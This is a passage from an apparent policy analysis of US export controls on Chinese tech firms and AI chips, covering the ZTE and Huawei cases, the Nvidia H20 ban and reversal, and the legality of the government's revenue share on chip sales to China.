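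ZTE's new suspended ban was longer than the old one, but the reversal also weakened the threat by showing that a phone call between presidents could end it. Brian Fleming, a trade lawyer and former Justice Department official, complained that lawyers could no longer tell whether a settlement with the government would be "blown up on Twitter."

### Huawei stays on the list and keeps buying

Ten months after the administration lifted the ZTE ban, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, effective May 16, 2019. Huawei, the world's biggest maker of telecommunications equipment, had spent some $11 billion with American firms in 2018, nearly five times ZTE's total for 2017. The listing came shortly after trade talks with China broke down. The official grounds were an American indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran.

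Once Huawei was on the Entity List, suppliers needed a license to sell it any item covered by US export rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would deny applications by default. According to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department could keep Huawei on the list indefinitely. Officials could still allow sales to resume without removing Huawei, by approving individual licenses.

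On May 20, BIS announced the first relief, a temporary general license that let Huawei buy what it needed to maintain existing networks and equipment. BIS kept extending it until August 2020, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020).

Chipmakers pressed for more relief from the Huawei ban. Intel and Xilinx executives met Commerce officials in late May, Qualcomm also lobbied the department, and the Semiconductor Industry Association arranged consultations for its members, according to The Star's *US chipmakers quietly lobby to ease Huawei ban* (2019). They argued that phones and servers used commonly available parts and did not pose the same danger as Huawei's 5G network equipment. One person involved said the aim was "preventing harm to American companies," not helping Huawei. Broadcom, which did not lobby the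 department, cut its sales forecast for the year by $2 billion, citing both trade tensions and the ban.

In late June, after meeting Xi at a summit in Osaka, Trump said he would allow some sales to Huawei in order to restart the trade talks, according to Inside Towers' *Tech Firms Advocate for Huawei Sales in Trump Meeting*. On July 22 he met the chief executives of seven technology companies, including Intel, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Micron. According to the White House statement in Reuters' *Trump meets with tech CEOs on Huawei* (2019), they praised his security policies and asked for timely licensing decisions, and he agreed.

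Chipmakers and Xi wanted much the same thing from Trump, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced him. Bolton's account suggests it was Xi. Capacity Media's *Re-election in 2020 shaped Trump’s response to Huawei and ZTE* reports Bolton's claim that Trump treated both companies' cases as chances to make personal gestures to the Chinese leader. But Trump's promise did not settle which products to allow, and the chipmakers' distinction between consumer goods and 5G equipment offered a way to decide.

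Approvals came slowly. In November 2019 Ross said the department had received "290-something" requests and was starting to send out approvals and warnings of denial, as Leonard and King reported in *Some Huawei U.S. Suppliers Get Commerce Okay to Resume Business, Others Denied* (2019). By then officials had approved about a quarter of the requests, denied another quarter and left the rest undecided, according to *US begins issuing some licenses for companies to supply goods to Huawei*.

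The administration tightened the controls again in August 2020, when BIS let the temporary license expire, added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list and widened a rule covering chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best phone chips. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because of this and partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand.

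BIS meanwhile approved 69 percent of American suppliers' requests to sell to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, granting 113 licenses worth $61 billion, as Freifeld and Alper reported in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. Suppliers to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, received another 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion. The period began under Trump and ended under Joe Biden. The public learned of the figures only because the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release them in October 2021.

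The $61 billion is a poor measure of actual trade. It is more than five times what Huawei bought from American companies in 2018, but a license sets a ceiling for sales over several years, and companies often ship much less than it allows. BIS itself warned that the numbers came from an "arbitrary snapshot in time," according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). Even so, a 69 percent approval rate is much higher than a presumption of denial would suggest, though the rules after 2020 were looser for products without 5G technology.

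The Huawei case shows that officials can keep a control and still satisfy much of the industry by granting licenses. A president who lifts a ban outright has to defend the decision in public, as Trump did over ZTE, but licenses are confidential, and Congress took months to find out how many BIS had granted. Officials could likewise restore a control on AI chips and then grant a growing number of exceptions to it.

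### The revocations of May 2024

The Biden administration cut off some of Huawei's remaining supplies in two steps. By early 2023, press reports indicated that it had stopped approving most new licenses to supply Huawei, although suppliers could keep using the licenses they had. That March, Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to BIS to ask whether it would revoke existing licenses too, according to the committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy*. BIS did not revoke Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses until 14 months later.

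Intel had benefited from the delay. It said in September 2020 that it had licenses to supply some products to Huawei, and it became the main source of processors for Huawei's laptops. Its rival AMD applied for a similar license and did not get one. In March 2024 Reuters reported that an attempt inside the government to end Intel's sales, which were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, had failed.

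In April 2024 Huawei introduced its first laptop designed for AI, the MateBook X Pro, with one of Intel's latest processors. The launch led Republicans in Congress to demand to know why Intel, an American company, was still supplying the blacklisted Huawei. Huawei had already embarrassed the administration the previous August by releasing a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

On May 7, 2024, the Commerce Department revoked licenses held by Intel and Qualcomm. Intel (2024) told investors that the department had withdrawn "certain licenses" for consumer-related sales to a customer in China, effective immediately. People familiar with the decision identified the customer as Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* (2024). Qualcomm said it had lost one of its export licenses for Huawei, as Li reported in *Intel Lowers Q2 Revenue Guidance after US Revokes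 Some Licenses* (2024).

Intel had forecast revenue of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion for the quarter. After the revocation, it expected to finish in the lower half of that range, but still expected revenue to grow over the full year. If it had been heading for the $13 billion midpoint, the revocation could have cost it at most $500 million that quarter, or about 4 percent of revenue. Its shares fell 2.2 percent the next day.

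This is the closest the United States has come to completing a snapback against American companies that were making money from the relaxed rules. BIS had imposed a control, relaxed it by granting licenses and then restored it with almost no warning. The revocations were still in force when Biden left office eight months later, whereas within a month of ZTE's ban, Trump had promised the company a way out.

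The revocation may also have cost each company only a few months of sales. Qualcomm had told investors days earlier that it expected no chip revenue from Huawei after 2024, because Huawei was replacing Qualcomm's products. Both companies had obtained their licenses in late 2020, and licenses generally run for four years, so these would probably have expired by the end of 2024 anyway.

The revocations also did not punish China for breaking an agreement, because the United States had received nothing specific in return for the licenses. They show that officials can end profitable sales when P is small and Congress is watching, but not what officials would do if the sales were worth tens of billions of dollars.

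### The A800 and H800

The chip rules put much more money at risk. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of that quarter's sales might be affected. BIS published the rule in October.

The rule covered a chip only if it reached or exceeded limits on both its processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS calculated processing performance by multiplying the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together.

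Nvidia kept the processing performance of both chips and slowed the connections.

| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in 2022 | 4,800 | 600 | | |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
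| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |

The A800 went on sale in late 2022 and the H800 the following spring. The H800's processing performance was more than three times the rule's threshold, but Nvidia could still sell it without a license. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese internet companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, $1 billion for delivery that year and the rest for 2024.

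By June 2023 the public knew that the administration was considering closing the gap in its chip export controls. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, warned that stricter rules would cause American industry to permanently lose opportunities in one of the world's largest markets, though she expected no immediate effect on Nvidia's results. In mid-July Jensen Huang and the chief executives of Intel and Qualcomm met senior officials in Washington, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan.

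The Semiconductor Industry Association made the same case publicly on July 17. It asked the administration to delay further restrictions until it had consulted industry and outside experts more widely about their effects. It warned that broad rules imposed by the United States alone could weaken American chipmakers and provoke more Chinese retaliation.

The administration went ahead anyway and published a rule on October 17 that dropped the test of connection speed, so processing performance alone could restrict a chip. The rule also added a test of performance relative to a chip's size, to stop companies from getting around the limits with clusters of smaller chips. It was due to take effect after 30 days, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia to apply the new license requirements to its data center chips immediately. Nvidia had been able to sell the A800 for about a year and the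 H800 for about seven months.

Nvidia said that China and the other affected countries had provided 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue in recent quarters. That revenue was $14.5 billion in the quarter ending in October 2023, so their share would be between $2.9 billion and $3.6 billion a quarter, many times what Intel lost in 2024.

Lobbying may have delayed the rule, which came out nearly four months after the first reports of the plan. But the administration had diplomatic reasons to wait, since Blinken, Raimondo and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen all visited Beijing that summer. Three days after the rule came out, China restricted exports of graphite, a material used in batteries. Biden still met Xi in California in November, and the rule stayed in place.

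The rule is strong evidence against the simple claim that chipmakers' China revenue prevents export controls. The country's leading AI chipmaker had billions of dollars in current sales at stake and its chief executive had lobbied the government's most senior officials, but the government issued the rule anyway. At a defense conference that December, Raimondo acknowledged that some chip executives were cranky with her over the lost revenue, and said that national security mattered more.

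However, Nvidia lost less than one would expect from its China sales, because chips were scarce and other customers bought those that China could not. In the quarter after the rule, Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion, even though China's share of it fell to around 5 percent. P was therefore low, though it would have been higher in a slump.

The October 2023 rule kept chips as powerful as the H800 off China's legal market for more than two years, until Trump opened the way for H200 sales. It did not affect chips already in China. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which rivaled leading American ones, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia also started work on its next chip for China, the H20, within weeks of the rule.

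## The H20 ban of April 2025 and its reversal in July

Nvidia kept the H20 under the October 2023 limits by giving it little processing power. The chip scores 2,368 (148 × 16) under BIS's formula, about 15 percent of the H100's score. That made it slow at training AI models. Running a finished model, or inference, depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which the 2023 rule did not limit. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress in April 2025, puts the H20 about 20 percent ahead of the banned H100 at inference.

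When BIS wrote its chip rules, inference played little part in developing advanced models. By early 2025, developers were using it to generate training data, and new "reasoning" models gave better answers by computing for longer on each question. DeepSeek released one of these models, R1, that January. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, partly because they expected a ban. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is about 1.3 million H20s, enough to more than double China's stock.

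An existing rule gave officials a way to stop the orders. It bars the sale of such chips for use in a supercomputer in China, defined as a system that performs at least 200,000 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would meet that definition, so the buyers would have had to spread their chips over nearly 500 sites to comply. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with China, put the threshold at roughly 4,550 H20s, but the orders far exceeded both figures.

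In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht defended the sales. He argued that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, and that a ban would depart from Washington's stated policy until then, which was to hold back China's most advanced AI but not its general growth.

### A reported reprieve, then a ban

On April 4, 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Officials had been preparing restrictions on the H20 for months. On April 9, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House had put the plan on hold after the dinner. One of their sources said it did so after Nvidia promised new investments in American AI data centers. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

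That same day the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The government did this in an is-informed letter to the company, so the public learned of it only when Nvidia disclosed it on April 15. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed. Officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 they said it would last for "the indefinite future."

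The dinner and the promised investment did not keep the H20 on sale. The report of a reprieve may have been wrong, the reprieve may have lasted only a few days, or the White House may have shelved a published rule and let BIS send a letter instead.

### What the ban cost

Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, so it could not easily sell its stock to other customers. On April 15, it warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) booked a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter ending April 27, less than the maximum it had warned of, because it found other uses for some of the materials. The ban also kept it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. For the next quarter, it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales, or about 15 percent of what its revenue would have been without the ban.

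AMD faced the same problem with the MI308, its AI chip for China. AMD (2025) warned of charges of up to about $800 million, and in August it reported booking roughly that amount. The company estimated that it would lose $700 million in second-quarter sales, according to Counterpoint Research.

| | Nvidia (H20) | AMD (MI308) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge announced in April 2025 | Up to $5.5 billion | Up to $0.8 billion |
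| Charge booked | $4.5 billion | About $0.8 billion |
| Charge as a share of that quarter's revenue | 10% | 10% |
| Sales the company expected to lose in its second fiscal quarter | $8 billion | $0.7 billion |

Nvidia could absorb the loss. It still earned $18.8 billion in the quarter when it took the charge, and its revenue was 69 percent higher than a year earlier. AMD was less able to absorb its own charge, which pushed it to an operating loss of $134 million.

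Compared with the October 2023 rule, the ban is stronger evidence that China revenue does not prevent controls. In 2023 Nvidia sold about $3 billion a quarter to China and the other affected countries, and sales to other customers soon made up for the loss. In 2025 it expected to lose more than twice as much in a quarter and had to write off chips it had already made or ordered. P was therefore higher than in any earlier case, and the administration imposed the control anyway, only days after Huang had dined at the president's club.

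### The July reversal

China had restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in phones, weapons and electric vehicles, and American manufacturers urgently needed the magnets that contain them. After trade talks with China in Geneva in May and London in June, the United States said it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to rare earths.

Officials denied at the time that AI chips were part of the bargain. When members of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June whether the administration planned to ease limits on advanced chips, he replied that it had "done just the opposite" and cited the H20 ban. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on June 12 that he had not approved any controls to gain leverage in the trade talks.

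Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm. The *New York Times* reported that by the end of the hour-long meeting Trump had decided to lift the restrictions. On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20 and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. The ban had lasted 96 days, a week longer than the ban on ZTE.

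BIS then took another 25 days to issue a license. At the end of July, sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Marine Link, that BIS had issued none and that billions of dollars in orders were waiting. One official described the agency's backlog of applications as the longest in more than three decades. BIS had lost several senior staff that February, so the delay does not necessarily mean that officials were resisting the president.

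Huang met Trump again on August 6. Two days later the Commerce Department began issuing the licenses, as Reuters' *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says* (2025) reported. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales, according to Fortune (2025).

The administration never removed the license requirement, so BIS could have stopped the sales again by refusing new licenses or revoking existing ones, as it had done to Intel and Qualcomm in 2024.

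### Why officials said they changed course

Members of the administration gave several reasons for the reversal:

- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to Reuters' *Exports of Nvidia H20 GPUs to China Tied to Rare-Earth Shipments* (2025).
- Bessent said the H20 ban had been a "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London, as Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reported.
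- Bessent also said that Huawei and other Chinese companies already made an equivalent chip, so a ban would only hurt Nvidia's sales and drive customers to its foreign competitors.
- David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip."
- Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that he wanted the Chinese to keep relying on American technology, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*.
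- In August Bessent said that H20s presented no national security issues, as Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025) reported.

The first two reasons are hard to reconcile with the third. If Huawei could already supply enough equivalent chips, China had little reason to give up magnets for the H20. If China did give something up for it, the chip was probably valuable to Chinese AI developers, and the risk officials cited in April remained. Those developers might have wanted the H20 even if Huawei's chips were as fast, because they were used to Nvidia's software, but then American sales would still be helping them build better AI.

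Officials' descriptions of the H20 also changed within weeks. In June Bessent called it "a very upper-end chip," though not the highest-end one. About five weeks later Sacks described it as obsolete. Lutnick said on July 23 that the chip had seemed powerful when the administration took office but had since fallen to fourth best and was comparable to Huawei's best, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025). However, Nvidia's newer chips already existed before those months, and the April ban was about Chinese supercomputers, not the H20's rank among American products.

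The administration published no assessment showing that the supercomputer risk had fallen. Its case for a lower S rested on the claim about Huawei, which the available figures do not support well. The Institute for Progress cited reports that Huawei's best chip had about 60 percent of the H100's performance at inference, which would make it half as fast as the H20. Kessler estimated in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Chinese orders for H20s that spring were more than six times that number.

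The magnets are a better explanation, because they raised D. China could halt production lines at American factories, and it had recently shown that it was willing to. Around the start of July the Commerce Department also lifted restrictions on chip design software, which Huang's lobbying does not explain. According to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*, it apparently did so under the framework agreed in Geneva and London.

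Huang's lobbying may explain why the H20 came back when it did. The London talks had ended a month before the reversal, and Bessent was still citing the ban as proof of toughness in June. The reversal followed within days of Huang's meeting with Trump, and the first licenses came two days after their next meeting. The trade talks may have given Trump a reason to relax the control, while Huang persuaded him to choose the H20 as the concession. If so, both the talks and the lobbying mattered, and the timing alone is not enough to separate their effects.

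On July 23, Lutnick said Trump had decided that the Chinese could buy H20s "if things are going well with China." That suggests the sales could stop if relations soured, but the administration did not say which Chinese actions would end them.

### Objections from Congress and former officials

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, had supported the April ban and questioned its removal. In a letter to Lutnick on July 18, he argued that officials should judge the H20 less by its rank among American chips than by how far it surpassed what China could make in large numbers. He proposed tying the limit to Chinese capability, so that American companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than its own. He also asked Lutnick to explain by August 8 what had changed since the ban. The Commerce Department started issuing licenses that day.

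In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks wrote that Lutnick and Bessent had contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony. They argued that either the administration was now letting China buy dangerous chips or it had imposed a costly ban on a major American company to gain leverage in tariff talks. They also inferred from the *Times* account that Trump had decided without consulting the departments that help administer export controls.

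Their second possibility is also a problem for critics of chipmakers' influence. If officials meant the ban as leverage from the start, they lifted it in exchange for magnets as they had intended, and the reversal is little evidence of Nvidia's power. Kessler's testimony conflicts with this account of the April decision, since he said that officials imposed controls only for national security and foreign policy reasons, so one of the two accounts must be incomplete.

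Twenty former officials and policy experts signed a letter of protest that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published on July 28. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. They expected the Chinese military to use H20s and the AI models that ran on them, even if civilian companies bought the chips. They also feared that China would ask for more after winning this concession.

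The letter also argued that the H20 used many of the same advanced components and factories as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that American companies were waiting months for Blackwells. If this was right, Nvidia could make up much of the lost revenue by selling to those companies instead, though it could not recover the money it had spent on finished H20s.

Chuck Schumer, Mark Warner and three other Democratic senators also objected in a joint letter to Lutnick, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). A day later Slotkin (2025), a Democratic senator from Michigan, wrote that the decision would undercut the military and American jobs "just to pad one company's bottom line."

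Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, was more worried about the precedent. He said China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had finally succeeded. Allies would now wonder why they should restrict their own companies' sales to China when Washington might trade away its own restrictions. Those doubts would make reimposed US controls less effective, because China could turn to suppliers elsewhere.

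In its public defense, the administration hardly addressed the objections about military use or precedent. Lutnick acknowledged that there had to be a line between chips the United States would sell and chips it would not, but he called the question of whether the H20 fell below it "nuanced." Nvidia's Huang said that civilian AI models everywhere should run best on American technology, and that Nvidia could lose its lead if Huawei won over the Chinese developers Nvidia could not serve.

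### China discourages purchases

The Chinese government soon made the reversal less valuable to Nvidia. On July 31, before BIS had issued any licenses, China's internet regulator summoned the company and demanded an explanation, with supporting documents, of the alleged risk that someone could track H20s or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors," according to an Associated Press report on CTV News. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

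Beijing had some reason to suspect a backdoor in the H20, though no evidence of one became public. American policy groups were openly asking for chips that could reveal their location, and the Institute for Progress had recommended that BIS encourage the feature as a way to catch smugglers.

In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had advised companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's comments about selling China inferior chips had insulted senior Chinese officials. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy more chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, so it had a reason to discourage H20 purchases regardless of his comments.

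Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in late July. It sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China, which recovered a little of what it had written off. In late August it told investors that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political obstacles eased. It shipped about $50 million worth. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that large orders had not come through because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

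China's reluctance to buy the H20 casts some doubt on the story that it had traded magnets for the chip, because it would presumably then have let its companies buy it. Beijing may have valued the precedent more than the chips, or it may have changed its mind after seeing how Washington described the sale.

In October 2025, China announced much broader controls on rare-earth exports, giving Washington an opportunity to withdraw the H20 concession. Beijing presented the controls as a response to new American restrictions, so the two sides disagreed about who had broken the truce. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software, but he did not publicly threaten to revoke the H20 licenses. Chinese companies had almost stopped buying the chip by then, so a renewed ban would have cost Nvidia very little and would have been a poor punishment for China.

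## The government's share of China chip sales

Before the Commerce Department began licensing H20 sales in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their China revenue from the H20 and the MI308. Trump later demanded 25 percent for the more powerful H200. These arrangements gave the government a direct financial interest in chip sales to China, which may give it a reason to leave controls off even without lobbying from chipmakers.

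### The 15 percent deal

Trump wanted the government to receive 20 percent of the companies' China chip sales but settled for 15 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2025). "We negotiated a little deal," he told reporters on August 11. Citing a person familiar with the agreement, Fortune reported that the companies accepted the 15 percent share as part of a deal to secure export licenses.

The payment became public almost four weeks after Nvidia announced that it would get licenses, so the administration seems to have decided to allow the sales before it asked for money. If so, the money is unlikely to explain the H20 reversal.

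The government appears never to have published a rule setting out the terms. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Two weeks later, Nvidia told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had issued no regulation requiring it. In a statement quoted by Capital Brief (2025), the company warned that any such request could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

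The amounts at stake were small. Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales by late October 2025, so the government's 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million (Nvidia 2025). AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, which would put the government's share at about $59 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay, but it is not clear that either company ever did.

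### Why the charge was probably illegal

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates insisted on this clause in 1787 because they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax their crops. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, says the government's 15 percent share is in effect an export tax. It suggests that the companies and the administration avoid the term partly because such a tax appears to be unconstitutional.

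The Supreme Court has read the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it considered a federal tax that IBM had paid on premiums to foreign insurers for policies covering its exports. The government argued that the tax was acceptable because it did not single out exports, but the Court held that even such a tax may not fall on goods in the course of export. The chip charge is easier to attack because it applied only to exports.

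The government could call the 15 percent a fee instead. It tried this in *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), defending a harbor maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of cargo value, but the Court unanimously struck down the charge on exports. A genuine fee has to match the service the government provides, and the value of a ship's cargo is a poor guide to how much dredging the ship requires. The 15 percent charge has the same problem, because reviewing an application to sell $1 billion of H20s might take little more work than reviewing one for $10 million, but the government would collect $150 million on the first and $1.5 million on the second.

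The government could also argue that it was taking a share of revenue, not taxing the chips themselves. In *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), the Supreme Court let the government tax an exporter's profits under the general income tax. But that tax applied to net income from every source, after the exports were complete. The 15 percent share applied to gross revenue from particular exports, and the companies agreed to it to get permission to ship them.

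Calling the payment a fee also creates a problem, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. Officials could argue that the payment is not a fee for the application because the companies would owe it only after a sale, but it would then look more like a tax, which only Congress can authorize. Congress could repeal the ban on license fees, but allowing an export tax would require a constitutional amendment.

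### Did the companies pay voluntarily?

The administration's most natural defense is that nobody forced the companies to agree. They had no right to a license, they could have given up the sales, and they expected to profit even after paying. Huang's later account of the H200 talks sounds like ordinary bargaining. He told House committees on December 1, 2026, that Trump opened at 50 percent, that he suggested 15, and that he accepted when Trump decided on 25 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). He also called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us."

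The companies' consent could make it harder for them to recover their money, because courts often refuse to return voluntary payments. Courts make an exception for people who had no real choice. In an 1884 case, a match company had accepted the government's unlawful terms for buying tax stamps, and the Supreme Court allowed it to recover the money because refusing the terms would have forced it to close. Nvidia was in a much stronger position to refuse, since its business was booming without the H20.

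The chipmakers' consent is a weaker defense against the objection that the government had no authority to demand the money. The ban on license fees has no exception for applicants who agree to pay. Such an exception would leave the ban with little effect, because anyone who pays a fee to get a license has agreed to it in the same sense.

The constitutional argument is similar. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court limited officials' power to demand money from a landowner in return for a building permit, even though they could have refused the permit. That case concerned property rights, and courts might not extend it to exports. But if an exporter's consent were enough to make a payment lawful, the government could tax any export by requiring a license for it and selling the license.

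Nvidia and AMD are best placed to challenge the 15 percent charge in court, but neither appears to have done so. Both need the Commerce Department's approval for their next sale, and they could lose more from lost licenses than they would save by winning. The charge is probably illegal, but it could last a long time if both companies would rather pay it than lose the business.

### Turning the 25 percent into a tariff

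The administration gave the H200 charge a firmer legal basis. On January 14, 2026, Trump issued a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Chips imported for American data centers or for repair are exempt, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

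Nvidia's AI chips are mostly made in Taiwan and could go to Chinese customers without entering the United States, so a US import tariff would not normally affect those sales. But the H200 licenses require an inspection in the United States before delivery. Nvidia (2026) explained in its August quarterly report that every H200 it ships under the licenses therefore incurs the tariff. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation rules out such refunds.

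This route avoids several of the objections to the 15 percent because a customs duty is not a license fee and Congress has given the president power over imports. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Section 232 lets a president charge fees on imported oil. The Constitution also allows taxes on imports. In *Nufarm America's v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld duties on goods that a company had brought in temporarily and then sent to Canada. The court treated the duty as a tax on the import, even though the company owed it because of the export.

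The remaining objection is that the tariff is in effect an export tax. The government requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States, exempts chips that stay for use in American data centers, and keeps the tariff it collects on chips that are then exported. Trump and Huang negotiated the charge as a share of China sales. The Supreme Court has sometimes looked past a tax's form, as in *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), when it struck down a stamp tax on shipping documents for exports because it amounted to a tax on the goods.

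A challenger could also argue that Section 232 does not cover chips that are in the country only for an inspection, because they do not compete with American products or make American buyers depend on foreign supply. But courts have usually given presidents wide discretion under Section 232, and the *Nufarm* decision favors the government on the export question. The tariff would therefore probably have a better chance in court than the 15 percent share, though it raises money from the same kind of sale.

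Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have tested it, and the government does not appear to have published a total of what it has collected on H200s bound for China. Nvidia's sales give a rough idea:

- In July 2026 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.
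- In the quarter that ended that month, these shipments were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue. The tariff on them would have come to about $220 million at most.
- In the next quarter Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China and then stopped shipping them, as Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported. A quarter of that is $600 million.

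The government has therefore probably collected less than $1 billion. The amount depends on the value Nvidia declares at customs, which may differ from the price its customers pay.

### What the money is worth to the government

The federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, or roughly $600 million an hour. Its share of even large chip sales to China would add little to that total.

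| Annual sales to China | Government's 25 percent | Share of federal receipts | Time the government needs to take in as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1.25 billion | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | 0.10% | 8 hours |
| $50 billion | $12.5 billion | 0.24% | 21 hours |

Huang told the House committees that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of it, the government's share would be less than half a percent of federal receipts. No president would need that money badly enough to give up a control he thought important.

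The share could even make controls slightly easier to reimpose, because it comes out of the chipmakers' profits. Call the government's share G. A snapback would now cost the companies P − G and the Treasury G. In Grossman and Helpman's model, public revenue does not get the extra weight that lobbying gives to industry profits, so the government reimposes controls if:

S > w(P − G) + G + D

If w is above 1, the government's share makes the right-hand side smaller. In the earlier example, S was 10, D was 3, P was 4 and w was 2, so the government left the controls off because wP + D was 11, more than S. If the government takes 1.5 of the 4, the total falls to 9.5, which is less than S, and the government reimposes the controls.

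The result would change if the president valued this money much more than other public revenue. Trump may well value it more, because he negotiated the share and can present it as a personal success. With w at 2, however, the share would make a snapback harder only if he valued each dollar of it at more than two dollars of other public revenue.

Small sums can matter more in Congress. In 2018 the expected loss of about $1.3 billion from ZTE's fine helped defeat senators' attempt to restore the ban on the company. A bill to stop H200 sales could face the same problem if Congress's budget office expected the tariff to raise money. If sales were $20 billion a year, the bill would appear to cost $50 billion over the ten years that such estimates usually cover. The estimate would be close to zero while Nvidia was making no such sales. A president could avoid the problem by acting through BIS.

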